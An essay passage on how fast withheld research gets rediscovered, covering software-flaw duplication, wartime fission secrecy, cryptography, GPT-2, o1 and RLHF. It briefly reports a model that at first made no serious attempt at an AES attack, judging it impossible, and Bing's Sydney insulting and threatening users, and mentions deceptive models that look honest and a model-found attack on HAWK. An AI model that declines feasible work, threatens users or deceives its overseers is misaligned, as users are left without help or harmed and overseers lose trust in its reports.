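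This explains why there can be long lists of simultaneous discoveries even though the average rate is low. People who compile lists remember calculus and the telephone, which many capable people were trying to invent, and leave out the thousands of minor results that only one team cared about. Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years is only 12 percent. A low average rate is therefore a poor objection to the argument from rediscovery when every AI company is already looking for the result, such as a cheaper way to train language models.

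The argument is weaker for what Clancy calls ideas that are "important in retrospect but not in prospect". Few people look for these, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a very long time before another tries. Capability advances that arise as side effects of safety research can easily be of this kind. Suppose a safety researcher studies how models represent deception and accidentally finds a way to make them cheaper to run. Every company wants cheaper models, but perhaps none would have looked for a way to make them by studying deception.

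### Discoveries that nobody else was near

Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed until several botanists arrived at the same laws in 1900. Because almost nobody used his paper in the meantime, the case is close to an experiment in withholding a result, and rediscovery took 34 years. Several people then succeeded at about the same time, which suggests that a discovery can be far ahead of its field when someone first makes it and almost unavoidable a generation later. A model that assumes the same chance of rediscovery every year fits such a history badly.

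Mendel's case also shows that publishing doesn't guarantee use. Barbara McClintock concluded in the 1940s that some genetic elements in maize move from place to place, but most geneticists dismissed this until molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Publishing an AI safety result would do little harm while AI companies ignored it, and little good if safety researchers ignored it too.

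Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell which discoveries depended on one person. General relativity might have taken decades longer without Albert Einstein. David Hilbert reached the theory's central equations at nearly the same time, in 1915, but he was building on ideas Einstein had already published, including the proposal that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Without those papers, Hilbert might not have been working on the problem. Similarly, a rival AI laboratory may be close to a researcher's next result only because it has read the previous ones, so its progress is poor evidence of what would have happened if the researcher had withheld those earlier results.

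If an idea came from a place where others in the field have no reason to look, that may be a warning sign that they won't find it soon. Physicians had listened to the body for thousands of years before René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816, helped by his experience of making flutes. Biologists can now see where a protein goes inside a living cell by attaching a fluorescent protein to it. That fluorescent protein came from research on why jellyfish glow, where someone looking for a better way to label proteins probably wouldn't have started.

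This sign is not very reliable. Lists of singular discoveries are as selective as Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiples, because they leave out odd ideas that led nowhere. A researcher who can't name a rival may have had an unusual idea, or may not know what companies are doing in private. Most of the losing teams in Hill and Stein's data did not anticipate their competitor.

Others may also get the same benefit without making the same discovery. If nobody had studied glowing jellyfish, biologists would have used the next best way to label proteins. Similarly, an AI company doesn't need a particular insight if another method cuts its costs by as much. So even if we knew exactly how long rediscovery would take, that time would overstate how long withholding one result delays a company in gaining a capability.

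### Software flaws that two people find

Computer security has better records of duplicate discoveries than most sciences, because two people can find exactly the same flaw in a program and both may report it. Governments also have a practical reason to want to know how often this happens. An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret to spy on others leaves its own citizens exposed if someone else finds it.

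Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained data on more than 200 exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. A private group had collected them between 2002 and 2016, and all relied on flaws that had no public fix at the time. Ablon and Bogart checked what percentage of the flaws other people had since found and disclosed. The percentage was typically 5.7 over a year and 0.87 over 90 days, the usual deadline that outside researchers give a company to fix a flaw, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Over the whole 14 years, it was 40 percent.

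The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, types of system, and programs with public and private source code, but found no trait that reliably predicted how long an exploit would last. They had few cases, so they could have missed a real pattern. Still, someone who holds a secret flaw apparently can't tell much about how long it will last by inspecting it.

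The 5.7 percent is not safe to use as a general rate of rediscovery. Boeck objected in a blog post that one group's collection can't show how many of the flaws other secretive groups also have. To know that, Ablon and Bogart would have needed everybody's collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that they had measured how often flaws become public, which is not quite what critics of government secrecy worry about. A constant 5.7 percent a year would also mean an average wait of more than 17 years, but their survival model gave 6.9 years. The two figures come from different calculations, and the 6.9 years is not a safe basis for a general rate either.

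In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap. They examined over 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted those that at least two parties had reported. The rate was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. An older study of Microsoft's security bulletins had found just under 8 percent.

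These are corrected numbers. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*, soon after the first version appeared in July. For Chrome, they had relied on duplicate labels in Google's database, but some of those labels marked reports that an automated testing system had generated or flaws that the same person had reported twice. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

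Part of the difference from Ablon and Bogart's rate comes from who was searching. People who report flaws in Chrome are examining the same popular program, often with similar tools, including software that feeds a program vast numbers of unusual inputs until it fails. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for other kinds of flaw and use other methods, such as careful reading of the code. The studies also counted different things. Herr and colleagues looked for repeat reports of the same flaw, while Ablon and Bogart checked whether secret flaws later became public.

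For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. This is partly because once the maker fixes a flaw, nobody can find it in the latest version. But discoveries also seem to come in clusters. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, which exposed private data on a huge number of websites, went unnoticed for about three years before two teams found it within days of each other. Any estimate of its yearly chance of discovery made during those three years would have been far too low.

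These studies suggest that the chance of rediscovery in AI research depends on how similar the researchers are. If ten laboratories use the same methods to look for better training techniques, their results should overlap like the reports on Chrome. A small group studying a question of its own is more like the private collection, and others may not rediscover its results for years.

### Discovery with AI

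These rates all come from research by people using at most fairly simple tools, so AI could make them obsolete. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to check that a message came from its supposed sender). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

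The researcher who directed the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of cryptography that HAWK depends on. The likely discoverers of such an attack, previously a small number of specialists, now include anyone with a comparable model and enough money. But experts had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make HAWK easier to attack, though they had not settled whether anyone could find that symmetry. The model therefore had a clear target, and it could test its answer by running the attack.

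HAWK shows how fast and cheap a first discovery can be, but not how often others duplicate it. Maintainers of widely used free software have better evidence. In April 2026, in a mailing-list discussion called "Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age", Jacob Bachmeyer argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a language model as public knowledge, since the model would give a similar answer to anyone else. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, replied that several independent groups using such models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, while maintainers prepare a fix in secret. Greg KH (2026), a maintainer of the Linux kernel, was seeing duplicates within a few days. In May, Bagnall (2026) wrote that "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws reported in Samba, a file-sharing program, came in more than once.

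A third is far more than the 12.7 percent that Herr and colleagues reported, but it is one developer's impression of one program, and AI may also have increased the number of people looking. The reports are still striking because they come from several projects and describe very short delays. Bagnall did not conclude that secrecy had become pointless. Language models also make it easier to turn a fix or an announcement into an attack, so it matters more that everyone installs the fix at the same time.

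If AI help raised the yearly chance of discovery from 3 to 30 percent, the average rediscovery delay would fall from 33 years to just over three. The chance is also likely to rise suddenly, because everyone with access to a new model gains the same abilities on the same day. Several people might then find a result within a week, even if it had seemed years away from rediscovery. A researcher who found something with a widely available model therefore has good reason to expect others to find it too. That reason is much weaker if the result came from an unusual idea that nobody else would think to ask a model about.

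Anthropic's other main result still depended on persistent prompting. The task was to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model at first made no serious attempt because it judged improvement impossible, and a researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new. In the HAWK work, one copy of the model dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another copy made it work. So two groups with the same model won't always get the same result. But a rival who hears that a result exists has a reason to persist where others would give up.

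Checking a discovery can also become slower than making it. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. An AI company can often test a capability advance by training a model and measuring whether it improves. Checking that a method reliably detects deception is harder, because a model that deceives well looks much like an honest one. AI may therefore shorten the delay before others use a result for capabilities more than the delay before they use it for safety. In the earlier formula, this favours publishing if safety researchers can make real use of the result.

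The measured rates differ too much in what they count to give one number for AI research. Each supports a narrower claim.

| Evidence | Rate | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom's survey, 1966 | 1.2% scooped on their current project, 63% at least once in a career | Scoops are rare per project but common over a career |
| Hill and Stein, protein structures | 2.9% scooped between deposit and release, 8.1% for comparable high-profile work | The chance that a rival is within months of the same well-defined result |
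| US patent conflicts, 1998–2014 | 0.02% of successful applications | A lower limit on simultaneous invention |
| Patents blocking later applications, as estimated by Clancy | At most 8% in a decade | A loose guess at later reinvention, despite publication |
| Ablon and Bogart, secret software flaws | 5.7% in a year, 40% over 14 years | How often one group's secrets become public |
| Herr and colleagues, reported software flaws | 12.7% overall, 10.8–21.9% by product | Overlap among people searching the same products |
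| Bagnall, Samba flaws, 2026 | "Maybe a third" | An early sign that overlap is higher when many searchers use AI |

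## When has withholding a result delayed others?

In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop their own field from publishing its most important results. Chemists in Germany had found the previous December that neutrons can split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might be used to power cities or destroy them. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared a reaction like this since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that the leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the reaction he had in mind was unworkable, and that they found secrecy alien to science. Szilard had also patented the idea of a chain reaction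 in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, an AI safety institute that studied his efforts, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

### Fission, 1939

Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission. He took his worries to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that American physicists might soon agree to keep such results private, and that a telegram would follow if they did. No telegram came for weeks. In March Joliot's group published the finding that fission releases neutrons, which Szilard and Fermi's groups at Columbia had discovered independently by the middle of the month. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia laboratories were working on the question, though both believed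 that laboratories everywhere were.

A chain reaction depended on the number of neutrons released per fission, which was still unpublished. Szilard's circle persuaded a group in Washington to keep quiet, won support from prominent British physicists, and brought in the editor of the main American physics journal. Joliot refused to join them in early April. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees. The French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if somebody else published first. A news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already published the French result, so the secret seemed to be getting out anyway.

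On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true value is about 2.5). The paper prompted a British physicist to warn his government, and German physicists wrote to two ministries. Official research programmes followed in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

It is hard to say how long withholding the neutron counts published in spring 1939 would have delayed others. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a nuclear reactor could run if they found a suitable material to slow its neutrons. None of them published this. Their agreement is weaker evidence of fast rediscovery than it seems, because they all started from those published counts. Only two groups had made the measurements, and one of them was willing to withhold its results.

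### Graphite and plutonium, 1940

The material that slows the neutrons is called a moderator, and it must absorb very few of them. The main candidates were graphite (a form of carbon) and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a low value. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually sided with Szilard.

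In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. Germany turned to heavy water and never built a working reactor. In 1976 Weart wrote that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this much less likely. A German calculation had found that carbon would work only if its neutron absorption was no higher than 7.8 millibarns. Bothe got 9.2 for his graphite, subtracted 1.7 for impurities, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself. The modern value for carbon is about 3.2. Part of his error came from using an outdated figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, as the Americans also did. Most of the rest came from boron, an impurity in the graphite that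 absorbs neutrons very strongly and that his method could not detect.

The German programme learned about the boron without an American paper. Wilhelm Hanle measured it at Göttingen a few months after Bothe's experiment. The German army's February 1942 review acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite, because purer carbon seemed practically impossible to make. Good graphite requires very pure petroleum coke. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of all kinds of coke. The Americans found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite the highest wartime production priority. Their first reactor ran in December 1942.

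So Germany's failure to build a graphite reactor is weak evidence that secrecy works. If the Germans had seen Fermi's number in 1940, they might have started looking for cleaner carbon before the war turned against them, but they would still have had to find it. The number was also less reliable than it looked. Park and colleagues think it came so close to the modern value because of errors in the experiment, and when the experiment was repeated in 1942, the result was 4.9.

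Another withheld paper was probably more dangerous. In May 1940 Louis Turner, at Princeton, predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. This was the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. Within weeks, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process without noticing its connection to fission. In July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, although he expected it to be plutonium's neighbour, neptunium. A German physicist therefore had the main idea about two months after Turner, but Germany had no reactor to make the element in.

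The protests over the Berkeley paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organise the secrecy Szilard had wanted. Journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to Breit's committee, which circulated sensitive ones privately and promised their authors eventual publication with the original date. Physicists ran this system without government involvement. It began only after the first steps were public, but it kept later American results inside the country.

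### The missing papers

According to a short biography by Scientific Russia, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals, concluded that the West was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

Flerov's inference was correct, but it may have changed little. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter. Stalin authorised new research in September 1942, and Physics Today describes how much Soviet spies learned about the British and later the American work. Soviet physicists had also thought of a bomb before Flerov wrote. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had urged the military use of atomic energy, relying on recent papers that were mostly published abroad. The German invasion in June 1941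 stopped Soviet nuclear research, so the gap that followed can't be attributed to American secrecy.

### Public-key cryptography, 1970 to 1977

Flerov could notice the missing papers because nuclear physicists had been publishing until then, but Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had published nothing, so nobody could notice when it made a discovery. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a different key for decrypting it. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ revealed none of this until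 1997.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and the same way of agreeing on a key that Williamson had found. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found essentially the same method as Cocks. Outsiders published the idea almost seven years after GCHQ had it, and each of the methods between two and four years after. As far as anyone has shown, they had no hint from GCHQ, so this is a cleaner test of rediscovery than fission, where every group read the same journals until 1940.

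But few academics worked on cryptography in 1970, and most of the experts worked for governments. Interest grew as computer networks spread and the United States prepared a public encryption standard. Most of the seven years may have been the time it took for an academic field to form. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman solved the problem about five months after Diffie and Hellman published it. GCHQ's secrecy also delayed its own work. Cocks found a solution within a day of hearing about the problem, but that was almost four years after Ellis's proposal, because GCHQ had told very few people.

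A related secret lasted much longer. The IBM team that designed DES, the American encryption standard, knew by 1974 of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it and, at the request of the US National Security Agency, kept the attack secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, about 16 years later. DES was public for most of that time, and many academics studied it. They could see IBM's design choices, but IBM had not told them what those choices were meant to prevent.

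### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model in November. Two master's students at Brown University had already published their own copy in August.

OpenAI had published a paper explaining how GPT-2 worked, but withheld the trained weights (the numbers that training produces) and the training text. The six months therefore show how long two students needed to collect similar text, obtain computing power and train a model, not how long somebody would have needed to think of GPT-2. The students also adapted publicly released code from Grover, a similar model that a team at the University of Washington had built to write fake news so that people could learn to detect it.

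OpenAI's restraint was also part of why the students made their copy. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious group could do the same, and so how futile partial publication was. One of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out in an interview that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month. If OpenAI had never mentioned its largest model, the students would have had nothing to copy and no policy to protest against.

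The copy shows that a malicious group with similar skills could have had the model by August, but not that any such group was trying. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) points out that a delay can still be useful if people use it to build defences.

### Chain of thought, 2020

A language model often solves a problem better if it first writes out its reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when it released GPT-3 in 2020, wrote in 2023 that people discovered the technique independently several times within two months of the release. People at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. If one of the discoverers had kept quiet, the technique would have stayed unknown for a few weeks at most.

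People had the idea of chain-of-thought prompting about a year and a half before most of the field used it. The Google paper that made it famous appeared only in January 2022. Christiano attributes the delay to how few people had access to GPT-3 and to the technique not working very well until models improved. A researcher who looked only at the famous paper would have badly overestimated how long rediscovery takes. However, this idea was unusually easy to find, because anyone with access could try it in minutes by typing a different request. An idea that requires a new training run would be rediscovered less often. Christiano was also arguing that innovations of this kind depend little on any one person, and this example suits that argument.

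### The first Claude, 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company said it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it wanted to be careful about demonstrating what the most advanced models could do. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when its model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could use.

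Withholding Claude probably postponed the chatbot boom by half a year or less, and even that assumes an unknown company's chatbot would have caused the same excitement. OpenAI already had its own models and its own methods for training them to follow instructions, so it didn't need to rediscover anything. It may also have known about Claude. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, the rumour shortened the delay that withholding Claude was meant to create.

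Before ChatGPT, people outside OpenAI mainly lacked evidence that huge numbers of people wanted such a product. Google had been testing a chatbot internally since 2021, and it announced a public one within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release.

### o1 and R1, 2024 to 2025

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI kept the training recipe private and showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying it. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with weights that anyone could download and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to display its full chain of thought. DeepSeek had already shown a preview ten weeks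 after OpenAI's announcement, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar model in the same week as R1's release.

Before OpenAI announced o1 in September, DeepSeek had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics, a form of training in which a model tries many solutions and receives a reward when it succeeds. The announcement confirmed that this was the right direction. OpenAI said that o1 had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and it included graphs of scores rising with more training and more time to think, which showed rivals where to spend their money.

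OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its models. That could have saved DeepSeek some work, but OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so copying can't easily explain how R1 learned to reason.

The 130 days also leave out OpenAI's private lead. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve some mathematics problems. Reuters later identified Q* as a forerunner of the reasoning work. DeepSeek needed 14 months, counting from that first report. A researcher deciding whether to withhold a result needs to know the delay from the day the result exists, which outsiders can't tell from the dates of the two announcements.

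### How far behind are open models now?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each major open-weight model (one that anyone can download) trailed proprietary models. It counts the days between a publicly available proprietary model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for R1 and 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The best open-weight model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

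Other measurements put open models further behind. Epoch AI found that they lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions developers cannot see.

These figures show a lag of about three to six months in scores, which may differ from the time AI researchers need to rediscover a rival's ideas. A company can match a rival's score without finding any of those ideas, or have all of them and still be unable to match the score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months because the United States had made it harder for Chinese researchers to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American companies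 had made their models harder to distil. The forecast did not depend on Chinese researchers becoming worse at discovering things.

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. It shortens the lag between companies because the copying company gets some of the benefit of a method without having to rediscover it. The White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. If much of their progress does come from distillation, keeping a training method secret protects its owner less than one might expect while the resulting model is on sale.

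Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. In summer 2025 Meta hired several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. An engineer who remembers which approaches failed can save a new employer months of work, even without taking any documents. A company that catches up this way has not rediscovered the results either.

Commercial decisions distort the lag further. @IT notes that companies now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, and that the wait for Llama 3.1 was 96 days. Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The open-weight lag is therefore at best a rough guide to how soon other companies will have models of similar ability, and it doesn't show whether they will also have a particular researcher's result.

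### Knowing that it can be done

OpenAI released o1 without explaining how to build it. A release like this still helps rivals, because it shows them that such a model is possible.

A made-up example shows how much it can matter to know that a rival has succeeded. Suppose a laboratory thinks an idea has a 20 percent chance of being workable, and that if it is, each serious attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. The first attempt then has a 10 percent chance. If it fails, the laboratory should become more pessimistic about the idea, and the second attempt's chance falls to 5.6 percent. After two failures the chance is 2.9 percent, and most laboratories would have given up. If a rival has shown that the idea works, every attempt has a 50 percent chance, and a failure means only that the laboratory made a mistake somewhere.

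When Bothe's measurements of graphite came out badly, he concluded that carbon itself was the problem. If he had known that a graphite reactor was running in Chicago, he would have had good reason to suspect his sample instead.

In August 1945 the British were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recording their conversations. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first doubted that it was an atomic bomb and suggested that such a bomb would need about a tonne of the rare form of uranium. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture in which he explained roughly correctly how the bomb worked and gave a far smaller estimate. He had received no technical details beyond what was in the news. Historians disagree about how much he had understood before, so some of this may have been remembering rather than discovering, but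 he had not done the calculation properly until he knew that the answer mattered.

News of Hiroshima also changed what governments were willing to spend. According to Physics Today, Stalin made the Soviet bomb a high-priority industrial effort only after the bombing, although Soviet spies had been reporting on the Western projects for years. A demonstration can remove doubt that a weapon is possible, but other countries still have to build the factories to make it. Even with stolen American designs, the Soviet Union didn't test its first bomb until August 1949.

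How much a rival benefits therefore depends on what was holding it back. Confirmation helped DeepSeek a lot because it had the staff and had already begun similar work. A company without enough chips benefits much less from the same news. Similarly, if a safety researcher announces a large efficiency gain but withholds the method, the announcement alone may persuade a capable company to look for it.

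### Why some delays were long

Delays were shortest when several groups already had the tools and the right question. Groups at Columbia and in Paris measured neutrons from fission within weeks of each other. Users of GPT-3 discovered chain of thought almost as soon as they could try it, and a similar idea to Turner's about plutonium emerged in Germany within two months.

In the graphite case, the others needed clean coke as well as knowledge, and the delay lasted longer than secrecy alone could have caused. Much of today's gap between AI companies may also come from a lack of resources. If a technique works only in a training run that three companies can afford, withholding it can delay only the other two, and the delay that matters is how long they would take to find it themselves.

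The purely intellectual secrets that lasted for years were in cryptography. Few outsiders were asking GCHQ's question in 1970, and nobody knew it had an answer. Academics studying DES were looking for attacks, but this one was hard to find without a hint. An unexpected side effect of safety research might stay unknown for as long if no public product showed signs of it. Once a company sells a model that is suddenly much cheaper, its rivals know there is something to find.

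These cases have the same bias as the lists of simultaneous discoveries. If GCHQ made another discovery in the 1970s that it has never revealed and nobody else has repeated, the delay is still going on and histories don't include it.

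## Did research on learning from human feedback speed up AI?

Between 2017 and 2020, safety researchers openly published work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. RLHF is the best-documented case of safety research with a large commercial use, but people who know its history well still disagree about how much it sped up AI.

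A newly trained language model only continues text, so if someone asks it for the capital of France, it may reply with more questions about capitals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps that turn it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers. Next they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choice by giving each answer a score. In the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(B's score − A's score)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to give answers with higher scores. They add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point, because the reward model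 is only a rough substitute for human judgement.

Paul Christiano, whom TIME calls one of the technique's principal architects, first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge a system's actions and train it to act in ways they approve of. He also expected simple versions to have problems, since people can't judge every consequence and a system might behave well only until it can do irreversible harm. He wanted to get researchers working on those problems. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail later.

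Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was practical. Their systems learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the systems did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach complex new behaviours. A prototype with language models looked unpromising that year, but a team under Geoffrey Irving completed a first version with them in 2019, and a follow-up made the method nearly ready for products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. His former colleagues then used RLHF to build InstructGPT, and when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had trained the chatbot in almost the same way.

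### Christiano's defence and the first reply

In January 2023, less than two months after that launch, Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' income, because imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good answers, worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more important, but he also thought it would become more certain that somebody would develop it. He argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly.

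In a footnote he added much later, he made a "wild guess" that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer (0.3 percent of four years is about four days). The estimate covers only his own part in RLHF and in OpenAI's early language models. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten.

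Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also denied that the work was bound to happen. He wrote that in the year and a half since GPT-3, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI.

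Both of those claims need correcting. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the gap was about two and a half years, which helps Habryka's case. But Lambert lists two DeepMind systems, GopherCite and Sparrow, that used RLHF before ChatGPT did. DeepMind was hardly independent either. Irving had moved there from OpenAI, and some DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper, so Habryka's reason for leaving out Anthropic would also exclude DeepMind.

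It is hard to say what would count as an independent discovery of RLHF, since any company that wanted the method could read the 2017 paper. Companies were slow to adopt it even though they could freely copy it, which suggests that few expected it to make money. Christiano's explanation was that the safety researchers had started before RLHF mattered commercially, and others would have done the work once it did. He thought the group that built ChatGPT, which he believed John Schulman led, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had convinced him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI.

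### What counts as the same discovery?

Christiano and Habryka could agree about most of this history and still disagree about whether RLHF was inevitable, because the term refers to several achievements. Researchers had trained simpler systems on human feedback for years. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, the 2017 paper extended existing preference-based methods to deep learning. It seems very likely that somebody else would have taken that step, but much less clear that anyone else would have had a version good enough for a public chatbot by late 2022, because that required years of work on collecting judgements and keeping the training stable.

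Whether a good substitute existed also depends on what the name means. Commenters under Christiano's post tested this by comparing two models that OpenAI offered in 2022. OpenAI had people rate a model's answers and trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the best ones. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which 003 was only modestly better. One person who had used OpenAI's models on most days for about a year found that the large improvement came with 002. Another had little success getting convincing conversations out of 002, and thought ChatGPT was plainly better on the day it came out. OpenAI may have changed other things between 002 and 003, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

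Even if the two models were equally good, both depended on people rating a model's answers. Some commenters counted 002's training method as a kind of RLHF, while others objected that it was only imitation. If it does count, the comparison shows that developers could have managed without reinforcement learning, but not that they could have managed without human feedback.

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, began insulting and threatening some of its users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought the result was too erratic to sell, and took it as evidence that the substitutes for RLHF were much worse. Another commenter blamed poor training, since text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA also lacked RLHF but didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Habryka's example depends on a guess about one model, but it points to a weakness in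 the earlier comparisons. They mostly measured the quality of typical answers, and a large company also has to care about the worst ones.

### A technique or a product launch?

Christiano thought ChatGPT caused excitement mainly because OpenAI had built it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. If so, much of the excitement was due to the decision to launch it. He expected the public to notice soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He therefore wanted to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, instead of treating $10 billion as money that nobody would otherwise have spent.

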